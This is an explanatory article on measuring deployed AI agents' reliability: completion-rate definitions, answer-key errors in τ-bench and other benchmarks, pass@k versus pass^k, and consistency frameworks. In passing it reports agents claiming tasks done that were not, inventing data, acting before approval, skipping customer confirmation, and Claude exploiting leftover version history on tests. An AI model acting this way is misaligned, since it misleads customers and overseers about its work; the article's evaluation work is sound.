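# Reliability metrics for deployed AI agents: tail completion rates, loop rates and silent failure rates

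## What an agent run is and when it counts as completed

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that runs it. The model works through a task by repeatedly calling tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, change bookings, issue refunds and write code. Reliability metrics describe how often agents do this work correctly and what happens when they don't. The usual metric is the completion rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Because it is an average, a rate of 90% doesn't show whether an agent fails one customer in ten at random or fails one kind of request every time. Three other measures give more detail: the completion rate in the worst 5% or 1% of cases, how often an agent repeats itself without making progress, and how often it fails without anyone finding out. None of them has a settled standard definition, and all of them depend on what counts as finished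 work.

### One refund request

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the $38 back. That request is a task: one defined piece of work, which an agent can attempt more than once. A single attempt, from start to stop, is a run (papers also say trial, episode or rollout). A run might go like this:

1. The agent calls a tool that looks up the customer by email address and gets back a customer number.
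2. It calls another tool with that number and gets the order: a kettle at $38 and a toaster at $52, delivered nine days ago and charged to a credit card.
3. It reads the shop's refund rules. Customers have 30 days, the money goes back to the original card, and the customer must confirm the amount first.
4. It asks the customer to confirm a refund of $38 to the card. The customer agrees.
5. It calls the refund tool with the order number, the item, the amount and the card, and the tool returns a response.
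6. It tells the customer that the money is on its way, and the run stops.

The trajectory is the recorded sequence of actions and results. After the run, a separate program applies the outcome check, which decides whether the run succeeded. Here it could check that the shop's database shows one new refund of $38 for the kettle, to the original card, and no other change. The completion rate is the share of runs in a stated set that pass the outcome check.

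"Agent" here means the model and its software together. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word the same way. If the shop keeps the model but rewrites the software around it, it has a new agent and needs new reliability figures.

### Percentiles, loops and silent failures

Engineers who run websites describe response times with percentiles. The p95 response time is the time within which 95% of requests finish, and p50 and p99 mean the same for 50% and 99%. Suppose that out of 1,000 page requests, 900 take one second, 80 take four seconds and 20 take thirty seconds. The p50 is one second, the p95 is four and the p99 is thirty. The mean is 1.8 seconds, which doesn't show that 2% of requests take half a minute.

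AWS's *AGENTPERF01-BP01 Define performance-aligned success criteria for agent workloads*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends setting targets for agents' response times at the 90th and 99th percentiles (p90 and p99). For quality measures such as task completion, it recommends a goal for the share of requests that meet the standard, for example 99.5%. Response times vary along a scale, but a run either passes or fails, so a percentile of run results can only be a pass or a fail. A "p99 completion rate" therefore has no clear meaning without further definition.

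An agent loops when it repeats an action and gets the same result without moving the task forward. It fails silently when a run fails and no error, admission or alarm reveals the failure. Many cases of both don't appear in an error log, because a repeated lookup returns a valid answer every time and a refund that never happened produces no error.

### Four kinds of evidence that a run succeeded

A team can judge whether a run succeeded by the program's exit status, what the agent wrote, another language model's assessment, or the state of the database. These methods often give different results. Below are four possible endings to the kettle request, with the result of applying three of the four methods to each.

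| What happened | Exit status | Agent's statement | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund made, customer told | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Refund tool answered "request received" and waited for a reason code that never came; agent told the customer the money was on its way | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Refund made, then the program crashed before the last message | Fail | None | Pass |
| Refund made without asking the customer to confirm | Pass | Pass | Pass |

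The exit status is the code a program returns when it stops. Every run has one and it is easy to collect, but it reports how the program ended, whether or not the refund was made. Cloudera, a data company whose software lets customers build agent workflows, defines task completion in its *Metrics reference glossary* as success or failure based "strictly on the execution status code of the final task". Under that definition, the run with the missing reason code counts as completed. The glossary's error rate would also miss the problem, because it is the percentage of steps that returned an error status, and the refund tool returned an ordinary response. An agent that never refunded anybody could score 100% for completion and 0% for errors, as long as its final task always ended with a success code and no step returned an error. Cloudera also lists scores from an LLM judge, such as whether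 the agent chose the right tool, but no metric in the glossary compares the result with a required one.

The agent's own statement is no better as proof. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. When the agent says the task is done and it isn't, the run is a false success, the kind of silent failure a customer is most likely to believe. The statement is still worth keeping, because comparing it with a better check shows how far users can trust the agent's reports.

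An LLM judge is a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether it succeeded. It has no column in the table because its verdict depends on what it is given to read and how carefully it reads. For some work there is no alternative, because no database holds the correct tone for a reply or the correct length for a market survey. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026), a suite of 300 agent tasks, compared its judges with people on 300 sampled grading items and found that their scores matched on 95%.

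The judge did worse in their other test. They gave a language model the full conversation, including every tool call, and the grading program's source code, and asked it to find the problems that their own grading had found in more than 2,000 runs. It missed 12 of 27 safety violations, such as irreversible actions taken before the user had confirmed, and 15 of 118 failures to recover from tool errors. With the server logs as well, it missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. Two reviewers who did not know which system had flagged what agreed with the rule-based grading on all 12. Twenty-seven violations is a small sample, but a plausible explanation is that the judge could read a rule and still fail to apply it line by line, and that it sometimes excused the agent's behavior. Code is the better choice for checking any condition that a few lines can express.

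That leaves the final state of the database. The best-known example is τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers, played by another language model, while following a written policy. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, multiply two scores that are each 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 only if the final database is identical to the required one. The second factor is 1 only if the agent's messages contain certain facts the customer needs, such as the strings "54.04" and "41.64" for two possible savings. The agent can take any path through the conversation and look up any data, as long as the run meets both conditions. The crashed run in the table scores 0 on the second factor if the customer needed to know the amount, because the agent never stated it, even though the database is correct.

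State checks require someone to write down the correct final state for every task, and each task must have only one. This is feasible in a test but usually impossible in live use, where requests arrive without a specified final state. The person who specifies it can also get it wrong.

### Which runs go into the count

Every completion rate is a fraction, and its denominator gets less attention than it should. Suppose a team tests its agent in 1,000 runs, with staff playing the customers, and the runs end as follows.

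| How the run ended | Runs |
|---|---|
| Request carried out, database correct | 700 |
| Request correctly refused | 80 |
| Handed to a person, as the rules require | 40 |
| Handed to a person without need | 20 |
| Customer left before the end | 50 |
| Time or step limit reached | 40 |
| Test environment broke | 20 |
| Run finished, database wrong | 50 |

The next table changes one rule at a time and keeps the earlier changes.

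| Rule | Calculation | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only requests carried out count as successes | 700 / 1,000 | 70.0% |
| Correct refusals count too | 780 / 1,000 | 78.0% |
| Required handoffs count too | 820 / 1,000 | 82.0% |
| Leave out runs the environment broke | 820 / 980 | 83.7% |
| Leave out customers who left | 820 / 930 | 88.2% |
| Leave out timeouts | 820 / 890 | 92.1% |
| Leave out needless handoffs | 820 / 870 | 94.3% |

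The agent did the same work on every line, so a vendor could publish 94% and a sceptical customer could calculate 70% without either making an arithmetical mistake.

A correct refusal should count as a success. Under τ-bench's airline rules, for example, nobody can change a basic economy ticket, so an agent succeeds if it says so and offers the alternatives the rules allow. Refusals are hard to check because the required final database is often identical to the starting one. *Veritas* (2026), a study that tests the outcome checks of several benchmarks, reports 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where the reference solution changes nothing in the database. On those tasks, the check cannot distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing, so an agent that crashed on the first message would pass. A company can avoid this by having its agent log every refusal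 with a reason and having the check look for that entry.

Whether a handoff to a person counts as completing the task depends on the task's rules. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited τ-bench and corrected a retail task whose answer key had the agent process a full return and then transfer the customer to a person. In the corrected version, the agent should transfer the customer without processing the return, so the handoff is the correct outcome. If the agent could have finished the task but gave up and handed it off, the run is a failure. This kind of failure does much less harm than a wrong refund and is worth reporting separately.

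Excluding runs that customers abandon is hard to defend, because an agent would then score better if it frustrated its most difficult customers into leaving. Some customers leave for unrelated reasons, but others leave because the agent has asked for their order number four times. It is fairer to apply the same outcome check to abandoned runs as to all others, so that a refund request counts as completed if the refund went through before the customer left, and as not completed otherwise.

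A run that times out counts as a failure, so the limit is part of the definition of completion. Cuadron and colleagues stopped every run at 30 turns, and any run that needed more could not finish. An agent stuck in a loop keeps going until it reaches some limit, so discarding timeouts also discards many of the runs that contain loops.

Leaving runs out is most justified when the test environment broke. *Veritas* ran the reference solutions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in its own environment. The reference solution failed its own tests on 22 of 66 tasks and produced no verdict on 10 more, and the environment for one other task could not start. *Veritas* dropped all 33 tasks, half the set. No agent could have earned a fair result on them. The exclusions were based only on the reference solutions, not on how any agent had done. A team that decides afterwards which runs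 were "broken" will be tempted to void its failures and keep its passes. Environment faults can also raise scores. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier runs.

None of this applies to live use. If a refund fails because the payment system is down, the customer still has no refund, whoever is to blame. For the test above, 83.7% is the most defensible completion rate, provided the team set its rule for broken runs in advance and reports the counts alongside it.

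### When the answer key is wrong

Yao and colleagues checked their retail tasks by running each one more than 40 times with an early agent and inspecting those with few or no successes. Cuadron and colleagues still found errors when they reviewed the whole benchmark by hand, and they list corrections to 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

The airline's policy allows a compensation certificate for a delay only after the customer has changed or cancelled the booking. In one task the customer wants to do neither, yet the answer key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate, so the agent could pass only by breaking the policy. Other keys required the agent to charge for bags that should have been free or cancel a booking before the customer had agreed, and some accepted only one of two equally good flights. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned airline set also lists tasks with dates already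 in the past, which made the requested action impossible. The auditors also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones too vague. For example, a simulated customer would ask to pay with "the credit card" while holding two, and the check accepted only one of them.

They estimate that the errors held scores down to about 70% for airline and 92% for retail. The effect on individual models was uneven:

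| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first. The gaps on the original tasks are small for three runs of 50 tasks, so the old order may have been partly luck, but a gain of 34 points is not. The auditors rewrote instructions as well as answer keys, so the gain reflects both changes. Some of the 24 tasks they changed may have produced correct verdicts all along. At least one correction only removes flight searches and a calculation from the reference actions, and neither affects the database.

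Other researchers drop the bad tasks, so the rate is calculated over fewer tasks. In *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), one GPT-4o agent scores 42.4% on all the airline tasks, 55.3% without the tasks that have wrong answer keys, and 60.0% when tasks with faulty instructions are also removed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) kept only the 26 tasks that the audit had left unchanged. Accuracy rose, and the agents' stated confidence matched their results more closely. The closer match is expected, because a wrong key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

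Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since added a broad set of fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, and leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of them at the first attempt. A τ-bench airline score is close to meaningless without the benchmark version. Errors in the answer keys also matter more as agents improve, because one bad task in a hundred is enough to undermine a claim of 99% completion.

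The part of a check that reads the agent's messages can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks for the total cost of the other upcoming flights. Two remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent answered $708. The database and all five expected tool calls were correct, but the run failed because the check looked for the text "1628", a total that included the flights the customer had asked to cancel. Anthropic reports a similar case from CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, where the grading marked "96.12" wrong because it required "96.124991…". After Anthropic's researchers fixed several such faults and gave the agent less restrictive software, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%.

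Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task no run ever passes is more likely to be broken than hard. This is a good way to find answer keys that reject every correct answer, but it misses keys that accept a wrong answer, because those runs are counted as successes.

### The right result by a forbidden route

In the last ending in the table of kettle refunds, the agent never asked the customer to confirm. That run passes every check so far but still breaks the shop's rules. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass on τ-bench may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run, and they give the example of a return issued without the user's explicit confirmation.

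Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure how often runs reported as successes fail other requirements. They ran three models on τ-bench, four runs per task, and had GPT-5 judge every trajectory using the policy and the answer key. They define a corrupt success as one that misses at least one of six further conditions: the agent had to obey the policy, describe it truthfully, do what it claimed to have done, report data as the tools had returned them, respect the customer's stated wishes and answer direct questions. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain.

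| Model | Retail, outcome only | Retail, all conditions | Airline, outcome only | Airline, all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

In retail, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on outcomes alone but lower once the conditions are applied. The models also failed in different ways. After a customer agreed to an action, GPT-5 sometimes promised to take it but never made the tool call. Mistral got refund amounts wrong and invented flight details.

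The reliability of these shares depends on the judge. Human reviewers confirmed 134 of 150 sampled violations and upheld about 94% to 95% of all 131 corrupt airline successes, so there were few false alarms. But they checked only violations that the judge had reported, and any it missed would raise the true share. The scoring is also strict. A clumsy description of a refund rule disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does, so 78% corrupt does not mean that 78% of customers were harmed. Wrong answer keys may account for part of the airline figure, since the agent that issued the forbidden $150 certificate would count as a corrupt success. They can explain little of the retail figure, because the audit found that errors lowered scores much less there. All three models date from 2025, and the shares for current models may well be lower.

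*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the outcome check to distinguish corrupt successes from false ones. A run is a corrupt success if it passed the check by breaking the rules, and a false success if it failed the check but the agent claimed otherwise. A team that counts only false successes will miss the corrupt ones.

Anthropic recommends grading what the agent produced rather than failing any run that departs from prescribed steps, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not think of. That advice works poorly for the kettle refund, where the fault was skipping the confirmation. Ye and colleagues have a workable compromise, which is to leave the route open but list what the agent must never do. They wrote 125 such rules across 86 tasks, and breaking any one of them sets the run's score to zero. Some cases are still disputable. Claude Opus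 4.5 once failed a τ²-bench booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Anthropic counts that as a better solution, though the airline might disagree.

### Where to put the pass mark

A refund either exists or doesn't, but many tasks produce a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to decide where a pass begins. In Claw-Eval each run gets

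$$\text{score} = s_{\text{safety}} \times (\alpha \cdot s_{\text{completion}} + \beta \cdot s_{\text{robustness}}), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

where robustness is the share of failing tools that the agent later got to work. A run passes at 0.75 or above. Ye and colleagues then ranked their models by the share of tasks passed in all three runs, and repeated the ranking with other pass marks. They compared the rankings by Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so the correlation translates roughly into the number of pairs that swap places.

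| Pass mark | Correlation with the ranking at 0.75 | Pairs that swap, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.65 | 0.87 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 0.82 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 12 |

Ye and colleagues reasonably call the ranking stable near the chosen pass mark, since only a handful of pairs change order between 0.70 and 0.80. At 0.90, about one pair in eight does. A stable ranking is easier to achieve than stable completion rates, because a higher pass mark can only lower the rates, and they can all fall a long way without changing their order. That may not matter to someone choosing between two agents, but a shop that wants to know how many of its customers will get their refund needs to see the pass mark next to the rate and to know that the team chose it before the runs began.

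## Why an average success rate misleads, and what repeated runs add

Even with correct answer keys and a pass mark fixed in advance, a completion rate is an average over tasks, and very different agents can share the same average. Take three invented agents, each tested on 100 tasks:

- Agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task.
- Agent B always succeeds on 90 tasks and never on the other 10.
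- Agent C always succeeds on 80 tasks and half the time on the other 20.

Agents A, B and C each complete 90% of their runs. A team that runs each task once will see about 90% of tasks pass with any of them, so it can't tell from that number which agent it has. Anthropic runs each task several times because a model's output varies from run to run. Repeated runs also let the team tell A, B and C apart.

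Two measures of repeated runs have confusingly similar names. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds, averaged over tasks. pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed, again averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues add outcome consistency, which depends only on whether the agent gets the same result each time, right or wrong:

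$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

Here T is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the agent's completion rate on task t. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task it passes half the time scores 0.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average completion rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 100% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Completion rate on the 5th-percentile task (fifth worst of 100) | 90% | 0% | 50% |
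| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

For C, pass^8 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5⁸, or just over 80%, because a task that passes half the time almost never passes eight times in a row.

B ranks first on pass^8 and outcome consistency, and last on pass@8 and the 5th-percentile task. A's rankings are the reverse. The rankings differ because the metrics measure different things. A firm that runs the same job every night needs it to work every time, so it should look at pass^8. A programmer who can generate eight fixes and test them all needs only one that works, so pass@8 is the better measure. A customer whose request is one of B's ten impossible tasks will never get help, however often they ask, and the 5th-percentile task shows this most clearly. B is also the easiest of the three to manage. Once the shop knows which ten kinds of request fail, it can send them to staff and leave the rest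 to the agent. It can't do this with A, because any request might fail.

### Eight runs of one request, or eight customers

pass^8 measures the chance that an agent completes the same request eight times out of eight. The chance that the next eight customers all get what they came for is a different figure, and the average success rate is enough to calculate it. If customers bring requests at random from the 100 tasks, each has a 90% chance of success, whether the risk comes from bad luck or from an impossible request. The chance that all eight succeed is therefore 0.9⁸, or 43%, for all three agents.

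Raising the average to the power k therefore gives the right pass^k only for an agent like A. For any other it is too low:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_t^{\,k} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_t\right)^{k}$$

The two sides are equal only when every task has the same completion rate (a case of Jensen's inequality). B's ten impossible tasks lower both the average and pass^8 by ten points, because the same ten tasks fail in every run. The calculation 0.9⁸ is too low for B because it counts each run as a new 10% chance of drawing an impossible task.

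Requiring an agent to succeed on every run can lower its score a lot. In τ-bench's original 2024 results, GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single run and 25% on all eight runs (pass^8). *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) quotes both figures but misprints the second as pass@8. If every task had had a 61% chance of success on each run, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. Leading models now do far better on the corrected tasks.

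### Estimating both measures from real runs

Nobody knows a task's true completion rate, so a team has to estimate it. If n runs of a task give c successes, the standard estimators, which Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, set out side by side, are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

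and the team then averages them over tasks. The denominator counts the ways to choose k runs out of n. The pass^k estimate is the share of those choices that contain only successes, and the pass@k estimate is 1 minus the share that contain only failures. Suppose the kettle refund passes in 8 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because two failures can't fill three places. Neither formula works when k is larger than n, so three runs per task cannot give a pass^8.

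These estimates vary widely by chance on a single task. The table shows every possible estimate of pass^8 from ten runs, and how often each would occur for an agent whose true completion rate on the task is 80%.

| Successes in 10 runs | Estimated pass^8 | How often this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 11% |
| 9 | 20% | 27% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 30% |
| 7 or fewer | 0% | 32% |

If an agent's real success rate is 80%, its true pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The estimates average 17% over many sets of ten runs, but any one set gives 100%, 20%, 2.2% or 0%. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), which presents a testing framework from researchers at PayPal, warns that an agent with 8 successes in 10, as in the third row, sounds ready for production but has only a 2.2% chance of satisfying eight users in a row. Ten runs are too few to support that figure, and the chance is 17% if the agent's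 real rate is 80%.

Their measurements have the same problem. They had a customer-support agent check refund eligibility 16 times for each of several simulated personalities. Its pass rate ranged from 88% to 94% across personalities, while the estimates of pass^8 ranged from 23% to 50%. The low and high ends are 14 and 15 passes out of 16, so one more failure cut the estimate by more than half.

Schmid (2025), in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, gives a simpler formula, $(c/n)^k$. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 8, it returns a sensible 17%, but it runs too high on average. For an agent with a true success rate of 80%, its average over repeated sets of ten runs is 29%, because lucky sets push the result up by more than unlucky ones pull it down. Averaging over a hundred tasks cancels most of the jumps in the standard estimator, but not the upward error in the simple formula. It makes sense to report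 pass^k for a whole set of tasks and the plain count, such as "8 of 10", for a single task.

### Where "97% and 34%" comes from

The figures of 97% on pass@3 and 34% on pass^3 for the same agent, often repeated in writing about agents, come from a hypothetical example, and none of the sources discussed here ran an agent to get them. Schmid's explainer uses an imaginary agent that rebooks flights and gets 70% of requests right, which gives 1 − 0.3³ = 97% for pass@3 and 0.7³ = 34% for pass^3. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) introduces the figures with the words "empirical testing reveals" and cites a marketing agency's blog. That agency's post on the subject, Digital Applied's *Building an AI Agent Evaluation Pipeline* (2026), credits Schmid's explainer and makes clear that the 34% comes from a formula.

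The pair is also an extreme case, because it is calculated with the same 70% completion rate for every task. This gives the widest possible gap between pass@3 and pass^3 for a 70% average. Real agents complete some tasks much more reliably than others, so their gaps are narrower.

### Coding agents: 60,000 runs

Bjarnason and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran three coding models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark that gives agents 500 real software issues and checks each fix with automated tests. They ran each model in two pieces of agent software and at two randomness settings, repeating the whole benchmark ten times for each of the twelve combinations.

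The model DeepSWE-preview, running in software called R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of the issues on an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and only 15.5% in all five. Devstral-2, a larger model from Mistral, ran in simpler software called nano-agent and solved 63.5% on one run, 76.2% at least once in five, and 49.1% in all five. In R2E-Gym, Devstral-2 solved only 34.9% on one run, so changing the software alone nearly halved its score.

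DeepSWE-preview's ten overall scores had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, even though its results on individual issues changed constantly. From one run to the next, the agent fixed some issues it had missed and missed others it had fixed, and over 500 issues these changes almost cancel out. A stable benchmark score is therefore no evidence that an agent performs consistently on individual issues. Because the changes don't cancel out completely, a team that runs a benchmark once could also easily mistake a lucky run for an improvement of two or three points. Across the twelve combinations, the best and worst of ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart.

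A language model normally picks each piece of text partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting it to 0 should remove the randomness, because the model should then always pick the most likely piece, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that one model's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they split up the calculation and which other requests they process alongside it, and this occasionally changes a word. Two runs of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of the text, and the agent then follows a different plan. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%.

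### Computer-use agents and unclear instructions

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) investigates the causes of this variation in agents that operate a desktop computer by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. On the OSWorld benchmark, a strong agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten.

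They first removed the randomness from three smaller models by setting the temperature to 0 and using a method that stops other requests on the server from affecting the arithmetic. This raised pass^3 from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three still did clearly worse on three runs than on one. Small differences in the desktop probably explain some of the remaining gap. When the researchers made purely cosmetic changes to the screen between runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

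Clearer instructions helped more dependably. The researchers rewrote the tasks to state what counted as success:

| Agent | pass^3, original instructions | pass^3, clarified instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

The rewritten tasks were based on the grading code, so they also gave the agents a better idea of what the grader would accept. Even so, the results help explain the original scores. If an instruction has two reasonable readings and the check accepts only one, an agent that varies its choice between runs will look unreliable even though each choice is reasonable. τ-bench's task about a customer with two credit cards is an example. A team that finds a task passing half the time should check the instruction for ambiguity before concluding that the agent is at fault.

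### Office work: CoworkerBench

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, November 2026) is a larger test of current models. Each of its 100 tasks is a simulated working day in which the agent has a job, such as auditor or customer service representative, and a language model plays its colleagues. The work is technically easy, but it is hard to know whose approval to get, what to keep private and what to promise. A run passes only if the agent meets every check for the task, and tasks average between five and six checks.

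The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning effort, solved 68.2% of the tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three graded runs, it solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. It solved the 32 tasks in between on some runs but not others.

In one of the 32 inconsistent tasks, the agent is a programming director at a television station, and a network broadcast has displaced a local show. The agent passes all the checks on one of its three runs. On the other two, it offers an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager has approved it, and on one of those it later tries to take the offer back. In 16 of the 32 tasks, at least one failed run included an action the agent was supposed to avoid.

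The 50% comes from tasks that are harder than a random sample of office work, because Barres and colleagues kept only those that at least one of four models had failed during development. However, the LLM judge may have been too lenient, so the true figure could be below 50%. Human reviewers checked 150 runs and disagreed with the judge on eight, all of which it had passed. Some of the variation may also come from the simulated colleagues, which choose most of their own words. Using other models to play the colleagues made no significant difference to single-run scores, but those scores are little evidence about consistency.

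The next table compares the measured results with the simple calculation that assumes every task is equally hard.

| Agent and test | One run | Number of runs (k) | All k runs | One-run rate to the power k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail (2024) | 61% | 8 | 25% | 2% |
| DeepSWE-preview, coding | 34.4% | 5 | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, coding | 63.5% | 5 | 49.1% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, desktop use | 70.2% | 3 | 61.2% | 35% |
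| Astra 6.2, office work | 68.2% | 3 | 50.0% | 32% |

Every agent here repeats its successes far more often than the calculation predicts. All of them fall between A, which fails at random, and B, which always fails the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the closest to B, though it had only three runs in which to fail. The table can't be used to rank the agents, because the tests differ and pass^k can only stay level or fall as k grows.

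Repetition matters even for an agent that rarely fails. If an agent has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, its chance of getting a given question right five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or 86%. Its failure rate therefore rises from 3% on a single run to 14% under pass^5.

### When one success is enough

Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving". Almost anything scores well with enough attempts. The chance of rolling at least one six is 17% with one throw of a die and 84% with ten. Brooker points out that people who use agents don't count one success in ten attempts as a success, and instead conclude that the product is junk.

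Brooker allows an exception for simple tasks with a reliable check and no person in the loop, which includes some coding work. If a company has good tests for its software, it can run DeepSWE-preview five times, keep whichever fix passes, and solve about 53% of issues instead of 34%, using five times as much compute. But the company needs those tests at the time of use. A refund desk has no equivalent of a benchmark's answer key to identify which of five runs succeeded.

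Pass@k is also appropriate only when failed attempts are harmless. A developer can discard an unsuccessful code fix, but the television station's advertiser has already read the offer. An agent that issues the wrong refund on its first attempt and the right one on its second counts as a success under pass@2, even though it has paid the customer twice.

### The Princeton framework

Runs can differ in more than whether they pass or fail. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous to put together twelve metrics under four headings.

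| Heading | What the metrics cover | How the team measures them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used | Repeat each task under the same conditions |
| Robustness (3) | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the change by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability (3) | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Compare the agent's stated confidence with its results |
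| Safety (2) | Rules kept, severity of harm | Have an LLM judge read the trajectory for violations |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it says it is 80% confident. It discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. The Brier score combines both into one measure of error. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier component. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average would hide the catastrophic behavior of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%.

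Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and work with files, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Accuracy rose a great deal over those 24 months, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. They coped well with tool failures but badly with rewordings of the same request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

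Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Both models are older than the best models in CoworkerBench, so the finding may not hold for agents sold today.

The website also explains a correction to the outcome consistency formula. An early version gave a score of zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree. Under the corrected formula, a task that passes four times in five scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. A smaller problem remains, because with only five runs the observed completion rate varies around the true one, which raises the average score. A task that truly passes half the time should score 0 but would average 0.2, and agent A would average 0.71 instead of 0.64. Princeton says the score is meant to describe only the observed runs. That is a fair choice, but it means that scores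 from five runs can't be compared directly with scores from fifty.

Readers also need an agent's accuracy to interpret its outcome consistency. The least accurate agent on the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.80 because it usually fails, completing only 16.7% of its tasks. Another agent completes 50.3% and scores 0.55.

This also affects the headline finding. Weak agents already score high on consistency and robustness, so the overall reliability score has much less room to rise than accuracy does. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The combined score's slow progress is therefore partly a result of how Rabanser and colleagues built it. The flat results on GAIA for individual metrics, such as how well agents predict their own failures, are better evidence that some aspects of reliability aren't improving.

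### Is reliability only capability by another name?

Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy because, unless they are perfect, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways, as A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that gets everything right would also be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could be certain of every answer without being overconfident. But they argue that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks, and that new benchmarks keep getting harder.

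For a given average success rate, pass^k lies between the average raised to the power k and the average itself. At an average of 90%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 43% to 90%. At 99%, the range narrows to between 92% and 99%, so repeated runs add little to what the average already shows. The objection that the average is enough therefore gets stronger as agents improve, and it may already be right for some easy, well-tested tasks.

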